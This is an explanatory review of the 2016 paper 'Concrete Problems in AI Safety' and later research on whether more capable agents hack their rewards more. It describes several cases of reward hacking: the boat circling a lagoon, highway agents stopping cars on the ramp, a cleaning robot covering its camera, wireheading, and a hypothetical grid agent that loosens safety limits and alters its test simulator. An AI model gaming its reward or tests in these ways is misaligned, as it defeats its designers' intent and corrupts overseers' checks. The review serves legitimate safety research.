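# "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) on reward hacking and capability

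## The 2016 paper, the boat race and how they were received

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Reward hacking, which some later writers call specification gaming or reward gaming, occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way that defeats its designer's intent. An agent is any system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game-playing program or a coding model. The prediction is a single clause in a long paper about accidents in machine learning, and the authors supported it with examples and reasoning, not an experiment of their own.

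Six months later, on December 21, 2016, Dario Amodei, who had by then moved to OpenAI, and his colleague Jack Clark illustrated the problem with a boat race from the video game CoastRunners in a short OpenAI post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of everyone else. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

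OpenAI trained an agent on the game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and those that earn more reward become more likely. The reward is a number, in this case the game score. Training produces a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which the agent picks its actions. The score was a proxy reward, a measurable quantity standing in for something harder to measure. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race. That was the true reward, which the training signal didn't measure directly. They had assumed that the score would reflect it, and on that assumption they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

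The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, and it never finished the race. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way.

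The agent in the boat race did not tamper with the scoring, so its behavior was not wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that delivers its reward instead of doing the task. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats wireheading as one form of reward hacking, though some early readers did not distinguish the two.

The boat race is thin evidence for the prediction about complexity. It involves one agent in one game, so capability, meaning here how well an agent finds strategies that score, does not vary. Clark and Amodei report no weaker agent that raced as intended and no stronger one that exploited the lagoon better. A weaker agent might have missed the lagoon and finished the course, in which case skill made the outcome worse, but it might equally have rammed the bank and stayed there. The experiment does establish that a proxy can diverge from the goal in a game that nobody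 designed to make this happen, and that an agent can beat people on the proxy while failing completely at the task.

### Who wrote the paper, and why

Three of the six authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei explained how the paper came about in a conversation with Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published the conversation that August as Conn's *Transcript* (2016).

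Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and Google, and he was bothered by how brittle the systems were. A recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers could do almost as well as a person but fail terribly on accents or background noise. He thought reinforcement learning made such failures more serious because it puts software in control of physical things. So he looked for what machine-learning researchers had already written about them. He found a fair amount, but it was scattered across largely unconnected parts of the literature, and much of it was tied to particular applications and written before the recent advances in neural networks.

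Amodei also knew a very different body of writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Both worried about machines far cleverer than people. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retell Bostrom's best-known example, in which a system whose goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. They place the shift from this largely theoretical work towards experiments in the years after Bostrom's book. Amodei found the two men's work thought-provoking, but for the time being he wanted his own research to stay with the kinds of systems people were actually building, and the paper was his attempt at a middle ground.

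"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The paper describes five problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money), safe exploration (learning without disastrous experiments) and robustness to distributional shift (coping with conditions unlike those in training). It groups them by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking both begin with a wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designer knows the right objective but cannot evaluate it often. In exploration and distributional shift, the objective may be right, but problems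 arise from what the system has not yet learned.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A side effect would be knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Reward hacking could occur if the designers reward the robot when it sees no messes. It might then switch off its vision, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who would point out new ones. If they instead reward it for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes in order to clean them. In both cases, the robot maximises the reward the designers specified without making the office any cleaner.

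The authors acknowledged that this part of the paper was exploratory. Reward hacking had a much smaller literature to review than exploration or distributional shift, and most of it was theoretical. They offered a clearer definition, six general causes and some preliminary remedies. They also argued that the causes were worth researching because the same few kept producing bad objectives in unrelated fields. This answered the possible objection that each bad objective is just one designer's mistake, with nothing more to study.

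### Reactions in 2016

OpenAI and Google announced the paper a day apart, both in modest terms. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Greg Brockman, credits Google Brain with leading the work and acknowledges that many of the problems are not new. It was meant for machine-learning researchers who wondered how much safety research was possible yet. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called all five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

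eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* said the problems in the paper would matter much more "as machines get smarter". That is a fair summary of the paper as a whole and matches its introduction, where the challenges are expected to become more important as AI capabilities advance. It is less precise than the paper's sentence on reward hacking, which is about the complexity of both the agent and its environment.

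MIT Technology Review described Google as trying to "carve out a middle way". "It's the right people asking the right questions," said Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a critic of vague talk about AI dangers, in a comment to the magazine. "As for the right answers—time will tell." When Amodei described the reception to Baum two months later, he quoted only the first sentence. Etzioni thought the scenarios were specific enough to allow real research, but was unsure whether such experiments would prove useful.

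Amodei said the response had been "extremely positive", more than he had anticipated, from journalists, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk. Nobody he had met had told him to drop the subject and just build better systems. Baum suspected that engineers were more likely to be indifferent, agreeing politely and then going back to work. Amodei had heard that attitude, but did not mind it as long as enough other people worked on the problems. He acknowledged what he called a tactical disagreement with the people worried about long-term risk. He wanted problems that researchers could test now, so that they could use each result to correct the next idea. He still thought the near-term problems were connected to the long-term ones, and told Baum that side effects or reward hacking in a system more powerful than people would lead to the sort of scenario Bostrom describes.

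He also recalled that the blogger Cory Doctorow had likened the paper's problems to those of child development. In his Boing Boing post, *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016), Doctorow compares the paper to a cross between a parenting manual and a management book. His example of reward hacking is mortgage brokers who won big commissions by mis-selling subprime loans. The example makes the idea familiar. It also shows that reward hacking needs only a loophole in a payment scheme and someone with a reason to look for it, not an unusually clever agent.

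Some of the warmest praise came from people close to the project. Karnofsky (2016), in a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy with the same title as the paper, was "very excited" about it and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of his organisation. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* on the Future of Life Institute's site, called the paper a milestone and judged side effects and reward hacking likely to happen by default unless researchers learn to prevent them. (She gave wireheading as another name for reward hacking, but the paper uses "reward hacking" more broadly.) The paper's acknowledgements thank both, and record that a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano. Their praise is therefore weaker evidence of a wide welcome than Etzioni's guarded approval, though these ties don't make their judgement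 wrong.

The paper drew little response on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. The link post *Concrete problems in AI safety* reproduces Google's announcement. One commenter liked that the robot's failures were not out of a Terminator film, and the few other comments were a digression about whether anyone could confine a superintelligence in a sandbox.

MIRI engaged more closely. Its newsletter for that summer called the paper a "very promising new AI safety research agenda", and on July 27 MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compared the Google-led agenda with two of MIRI's own. MIRI saw the main difference as where to begin. Its older agenda started from the least understood long-term problems, because those would need the most work and might change how the whole subject was understood. Amodei and his co-authors started from the long-term problems that already applied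 to existing systems, because those were easiest to connect with what researchers were doing.

The post also matches the agendas topic by topic, and it pairs reward hacking with MIRI's work on "generalizable environmental goals", which refer to the state of the world rather than to an agent's sensory data. If the cleaning robot's goal were an image without dirt, it could succeed by shutting its eyes, which would not help if its goal were a clean office. MIRI presented using such goals as one strategy against reward hacking and did not claim to know how to carry it out.

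### What other researchers did with it

The boat race soon became a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017). They built a set of small environments at DeepMind, each on a grid of at most ten by ten cells, to make safety problems measurable. They credited the reward-gaming problem to Clark and Amodei's post and the side-effects problem to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

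Each environment has a reward function, R, which the agent sees and learns from, and a performance function, R\*, which is hidden from the agent and scores how well it does what the designers want. The researchers call a difference between R and R\* a specification problem. R is the proxy and R\* is the true reward, but here both are numbers, so anyone can compute the gap between them.

In the boat race environment, the agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise. R\* is the agent's clockwise motion around the track minus its counter-clockwise motion, over 100 steps. If the agent repeatedly steps onto an arrow tile and back off, it gets 3 points every second move, the same rate as driving laps, but its clockwise and counter-clockwise moves cancel and R\* stays around zero. In CoastRunners, staying in the lagoon scored more than racing, whereas here the two strategies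 score the same, so the visible reward gives the agent no reason to prefer racing.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. With some tuning, both learned to optimise the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden performance functions of the specification problems. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm can detect that its reward is wrong. They also raised the objection that the test is unfair, because an agent has no way to tell whether shuttling over one tile is a cheat or a clever solution. They replied that designers of real systems face the same problem, and that an agent should ideally infer what people meant, for instance by learning about rewards from more than one source.

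The boat race appeared again three years later in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that drew on a list of around 60 examples. The post describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add for intermediate steps to make learning easier, but in OpenAI's account hitting targets was how the game itself kept score. *Specification gaming* is more direct about capability than the 2016 paper. It argues that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. This claim rests on reasoning, since the list collects cases of gaming without measuring how the rate changes with skill.

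The AI Incident Database records the boat race as *Incident 65*. The entry lists OpenAI as both the developer and the party the system harmed, and classifies the failure as one of specification. An automated label on the entry places the event after deployment, which is odd for an agent in a training experiment.

Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the paper's authors, helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). This roadmap no longer gave reward hacking its own heading, and it replaced the 2016 paper's five problems with four broader ones: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", meaning the hazards of deployment.

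### The objection from real accidents

By then Raji and Dobbe (2024) had made a serious criticism of the paper's framework. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they compared three of the five problems with real accidents and failures. (Their paper seems to have been written well before 2024, since its newest references are from 2020.) In each case they found that the 2016 paper's vocabulary described part of what went wrong but missed the most important part.

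For safe exploration, they used self-driving cars as the example. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that Uber's managers could review how drivers behaved but rarely did so, and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A purely technical reading would include only the inattentive supervisor and the system's lack of a fallback. In the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, the driver could have overridden the car at any time, but he had come to rely on it too much to be ready.

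Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed customers' viewing records and led to a class action. They point out that a company may foresee such harm and accept it because it falls on people with less power, whereas the 2016 paper treats side effects as things a designer failed to foresee. For scalable oversight, they chose IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented access to patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles, and the centre closed the programme before any physician trusted the tool with a patient.

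Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should study errors in engineering practice as well as flaws in formal design, test its categories against real cases, and let people other than developers help define what counts as safe. This is a persuasive correction to the taxonomy. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions implementation errors and lists fairness, privacy and policy as neighbouring subjects, but institutions have little place in its explanation of accidents. The boat race fits the criticism fairly well. One could attribute it to a faulty reward function, or to a team that put a game into a benchmark without first checking that its score tracked progress in the race.

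However, reward hacking was not among the three problems they re-examined, and none of their cases involves an agent that finds and exploits a loophole. Their argument therefore concerns how much of real-world harm the 2016 framework explains, and does not affect the prediction about reward hacking.

A later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), discusses both papers and used the 2016 paper as one of 11 starting points for a survey of 383 mostly peer-reviewed works. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh agreed with Raji and Dobbe that research should join social and technical questions. They found that earlier attempts to connect concrete near-term problems with long-term existential ones still divided the two, and they doubted this division because the same concepts kept appearing on both sides. Among their eight types of risk, "undesirable behavior", which includes agents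 bypassing their reward signals, was the least studied, while noisy data and outliers were the most studied. Their search stopped in November 2023 and mostly left out preprints, where much safety research first appears, so the count probably understates how much attention reward hacking was getting.

The paper is now a standard citation in work on language models. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents that misuse their tools, credits it with systematically highlighting reward hacking as a core safety challenge. Such citations show the paper's influence but do not test its prediction. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the 2016 agenda has not settled the matter. It describes developers who find a hack, patch the reward and then meet a new hack where they were not looking, which is close to the case-by-case repair that Amodei and his co-authors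 had argued against. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical problem to the 2016 paper. It finds that after ten years the field still lacks a theory of when and why reward hacking happens, and turns to criminology for one.

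## Why the paper expected stronger agents to exploit rewards more

The prediction rests mostly on an argument about complexity. In their section on reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues discuss complicated reward functions, the strategies available to an agent, and agents that act over longer timescales. The word "capability" does not appear in the section, and "capable" appears once, in a warning that a strong enough agent might recognise a trap. Shortening the prediction to "more capable agents hack more" skips several steps in the argument.

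Some of those steps appear earlier in the paper, in a list of three trends expected to make accidents a bigger problem. Reinforcement learning, which ties an agent closely to its surroundings, was becoming more promising. Agents and environments were becoming more complex. Systems were also gaining autonomy, which could let them do damage that people couldn't correct. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that an agent may have to be "quite sophisticated" before it can hack its reward dangerously, and suggests this as a reason so few people had studied the problem.

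### Four claims in one prediction

These passages contain four claims, and each could be true without the others.

One reason is that complex systems contain more hacks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares them with computer programs, where bugs become much more likely as the program grows. Similarly, it argues, a complicated agent with many available strategies is more likely to have some workable way of gaming its reward, whether or not any agent ever finds it.

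The paper is least explicit about why stronger agents would find more of the hacks. It relies on the remark about sophistication and on a picture of training as a contest, in which a potentially powerful agent probes a reward function that cannot respond. One of the paper's examples counts against this expectation. A genetic algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, was meant to evolve a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC. The algorithm had no understanding of radios, so a blind search with enough attempts can find a hack that few engineers would think of.

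"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also predicted that hacks by stronger agents would do more harm. In the simple systems of 2016, designers could usually fix a bad reward without much harm. An advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop loses some revenue until someone replaces it. An agent that runs for a long time is more worrying, because once it has found an easy source of reward it "won't be inclined to stop".

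Finally, hacks may be harder to catch. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that even in existing systems, hacks often go undetected when they occur inside a larger system.

The number of known reward hacks is incomplete evidence of the danger they pose. If a company moves an agent from a video game to a power station, each hack does more harm even if the agent hacks no more often. A stronger agent might also hack less but hide it better, in which case a fall in known hacks would not be reassuring.

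### The six causes

The paper traces reward hacking to six causes. They do not all get worse for the same reason.

With *partially observed goals*, the designer wants a change in the world but can only reward what the agent's sensors report, so the cleaning robot can gain reward by closing its eyes. In theory, some reward based on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true one, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice. The problem is worse in larger, more complex environments, since a robot sees a smaller share of a large, cluttered building than of a bare room. It depends much less on the agent's strength, because a robot needs no skill to close its eyes.

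The *complicated systems* argument compares reward hacks to software bugs, because a bigger system has more flaws. The paper's example is Super Mario, where a player can in principle execute arbitrary code from inside the game. The agent's strength matters as well as the system's complexity, since such an exploit takes a long, precise sequence of moves that a weak agent is unlikely to find. But a complicated agent is not necessarily a strong one, and the comparison with bugs is only about complexity.

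*Abstract rewards* arise when the goal is a concept, such as whether a room is tidy, that a neural network has to learn to recognise. Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that lead them to badly wrong answers. A learned reward may be far too high in some unusual situations. The difficulty of the task creates this flaw, and the strength of the agent's search affects whether it finds those situations.

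*Goodhart's law* is the cause most directly tied to an agent's strength. A measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. In the paper's example, a designer notices that the robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then uses more bleach than it needs, or pours bleach down the drain. This can happen without any change in the office if the robot optimises the measure harder.

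*Feedback loops* can distort a reward even when the agent is weak and the environment is simple. If an advertising algorithm shows popular ads in larger type, those ads get more clicks and are shown in still larger type, so a brief burst of popularity becomes permanent dominance without the algorithm ever searching for a loophole. The distortion grows the longer the loop runs, which fits the paper's concern about long timescales better than its concern about sophisticated agents.

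"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term *environmental embedding* for the fact that a reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent might reach it. A board-game agent, for example, could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. The paper describes this problem, called wireheading, as especially hard to avoid, and as most worrying when a person supplies the reward, since the agent could then gain by coercing that person. The problem worsens as agents get stronger. Strength here means how much of the world an agent's actions can affect, so an agent that can only choose legal moves cannot touch the sensor, however well it plays.

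### An illustration with three strategies

A small example with invented numbers shows how a stronger search can make things better and then much worse. Suppose a cleaning robot has three possible strategies:

| Strategy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping at random | 4 | 4 |
| Sweeping systematically | 8 | 8 |
| Covering its camera | 10 | 0 |

The robot adopts whichever strategy has the highest proxy reward among those it has found. A weak search finds only random sweeping, and the true reward is 4. A better search also finds systematic sweeping, and the true reward rises to 8. The strongest search finds all three strategies, so the robot covers its camera, which raises the proxy reward to 10 and lowers the true reward to 0. Until that last step, both rewards rise together, so anyone watching them would have good reason to trust the proxy.

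Now suppose that covering the camera earns only 6. A robot with the strongest search still finds this trick, but it sweeps systematically because that scores 8. A robot with a moderately strong search might find random sweeping and the camera trick but not systematic sweeping, so it would cover its camera. A stronger search would fix this.

The argument that stronger agents will hack their rewards more works only if some hack outscores the best honest strategy. The boat race met this condition, since circling the lagoon earned more than finishing the course. Other tasks may not, because stronger agents also get better at honest work. But there are some reasons to expect that they will. The reward for honest work is often limited, since an office can only get so clean, while the reward from exploiting a bug in the reward function may have no limit. Hacks can also be quicker. Cleaning the office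 and covering the camera both leave no messes in view, but covering the camera takes a second.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when optimising a proxy could lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

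In their own example, a cleaning robot has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that counts all rooms equally is unhackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because it still ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone, though the owner would now prefer the kitchen.

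The main theorem is much less encouraging. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two such sums rise in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies close to the best does not help, because the same small changes are available there.

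The three-strategy robot shows how mixing strategies by chance causes the trouble. If covering the camera earns a proxy reward of 3, the proxy ranks the three strategies correctly. But a robot that sweeps systematically on two days in five and covers its camera on the rest averages 5 on the proxy and 3.2 on the true reward. Random sweeping earns 4 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking.

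This supports the claim that hacks exist almost everywhere, but it does not show that stronger agents use them. In the last example, systematic sweeping is the best policy under either reward, so a strong enough optimiser behaves perfectly even though the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless mismatches, such as a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change for no extra proxy reward. They do warn that better optimisation often produces a different kind of behaviour. In one widely studied simulation, a running robot learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

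Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what people usually mean. The proxy must correlate with the true reward with respect to a chosen base policy, and a policy optimised for the proxy must earn less true reward than that base policy. If the base policy is random sweeping, the robot hacks when covering the camera earns 10. It does not hack when covering the camera earns 6, provided its search is strong enough to find systematic sweeping. Under this definition, whether an agent hacks depends on the policy it finds.

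### A theorem about very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, modelled the agent's capability mathematically. Their agent is capable in the sense that it knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and the objective is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes rather than the agent's actions.

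This definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network has learned nothing, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, which would probably be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance levels of these two robots.

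The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the threshold, and q is the average true reward from expertly pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half that reward's standard deviation. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives.

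For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list of outcomes might have millions or billions of entries. No designer could supply that much, so a sufficiently capable agent leads to catastrophe. They imagine an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for keeping outages rare and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designers could patch either trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every trick beforehand.

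Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the values of v, q and p. With illustrative values of v = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is trivial. With p at one in a trillion, it gives about 500 gigabytes. These figures are minimums, but the estimate in terabytes still looks too high, because the bracketed term depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on the length of a full description of one.

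The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement may stay just as large if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They also assume that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what the environment makes attainable. This is harder to accept because people's preferences developed in the world where the agent will act.

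A third result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. They penalize the agent for straying from the harmless, uninformed policies, and they vary how strongly it optimizes the proxy relative to that penalty. However little information the designer can provide, the agent does better than those policies with some proxy and some strength of optimization. The proof requires that policies which look equally good beforehand sometimes turn out differently. Together the theorems match the cleaning robot's path from 4 to 8 to 0, but they describe only a suitably limited agent and an extremely capable one. They do not show that hacking increases steadily in between, or that a designer would find the right proxy.

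By November 2026, the three authors had changed their definition of catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the earlier one "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve, which is not obvious. The new definition compares an agent's performance with two baselines: what would happen if nobody deployed it, and a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In a small grid world, these two baselines are worth about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scored 3.9 would be halfway to catastrophe. The inequality in the earlier theorem still holds, but it is less clear that falling below the old threshold should count as a catastrophe.

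### Does the agent have to want reward?

The agent in these theorems maximises its proxy by definition. Four years earlier, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner had argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents like that. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He thinks most trained agents will not do this, because reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than something the agent receives and enjoys.

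Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The button strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash, picking it up and carrying it. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its behaviour. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button, since its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, not thoughts about buttons. If the robot cares about clearing trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button.

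The obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that consciously pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward. This is a good answer to the claim that training must produce reward-seeking, but a weaker reason to predict that reward-seeking will not appear. Wherever doing the task and getting the reward require different behaviour, an agent that aims at reward will score higher, and training will tend to favour it if it ever arises.

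The claim Turner disputes is closest to the paper's sixth cause, in which the agent tampers with its own reward. He concludes that wireheading was never likely without a specific account of how training would produce it. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without using a model of the environment to plan.

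Most reward hacking does not require a reward optimiser, however. The boat needed no concept of a score. It happened to hit targets in the lagoon, the points strengthened the moves that had led there, and it circled more. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* says a model hacks its reward if it behaves in an undesired way that scores highly on the reward function used to train it. Under this definition, diagnosing reward hacking requires knowing how the model was trained, but not its motives. Turner makes the same distinction in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, where he recalls nearly conceding that language models had proved him partly wrong, before remembering that his essay had not been about specification gaming.

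Turner's objection still matters for the claim that stronger agents find more hacks, because an agent can find a hack in two ways. It can stumble on one during training and have it reinforced, which only requires trying the right actions at some point. It can also work out from its understanding of the situation that a hack would score well, and choose it for that reason. The second way could work in situations that are new to the agent, and it should improve with the agent's understanding, but the agent has to care about the score or something close to it. Turner has since dropped one of his reasons for doubting that agents would care. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after its other values had formed, but a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

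## What experiments found about capability and reward hacking

Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), each took part in an early experiment in 2022 on whether stronger agents exploit their rewards more. Steinhardt's experiment found that they often do, while Schulman's found almost no difference.

### Two early tests

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. They varied capability mostly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases.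 In four of those, it dropped sharply at a phase transition, a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes in kind.

In one traffic case, the agent controls cars joining a highway from a ramp, and simulated human drivers drive the other cars. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merge their cars, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks keep their cars stopped on the ramp. This raises the average speed because far more cars are on the highway than on the ramp, but the average commute gets much longer because the cars on the ramp are stuck. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little reason to distrust average speed as a reward.

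Riverraid came out the other way. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, lived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, but Pan and colleagues do not link the bug to larger networks.)

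The kind of flaw mattered as well. The true reward fell in three of the four cases where the flawed reward measured the wrong thing, such as average speed, but in only one of the four where it measured the right things in the wrong proportions. The researchers built all nine flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice.

It is debatable whether the larger networks hacked the reward in the COVID case. They imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason for it.

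The effect of capability on reward hacking could also depend on how capability was measured. One Riverraid reward put too little weight on smooth flying, which did no damage as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on such a reward for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied language models. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy reward so far that the true reward stalls or falls. Their proxy came from a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices to supply the proxy.

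With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward since training began. The distance d measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). A larger α means more early improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero by d = 7.4. Halving β raises the peak to about 5 and delays it until d = 20. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could be optimised further against a better proxy before true reward began to fall.

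They then trained two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less. They had thought it might overoptimise faster, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. In this experiment, too much optimisation lowered the true reward, and using a larger policy did not make the problem worse.

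Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the formula might not hold for models that were. The result therefore has little bearing on an agent that works out how its reward operates and plans to exploit it.

A paper from September 2026 adds a limit that no amount of optimisation can overcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

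σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the distance the policy may move, here d squared. M is the number of comparisons between answers in the preference data, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps only slowly, as increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises the square root of log M by only about 40 percent.

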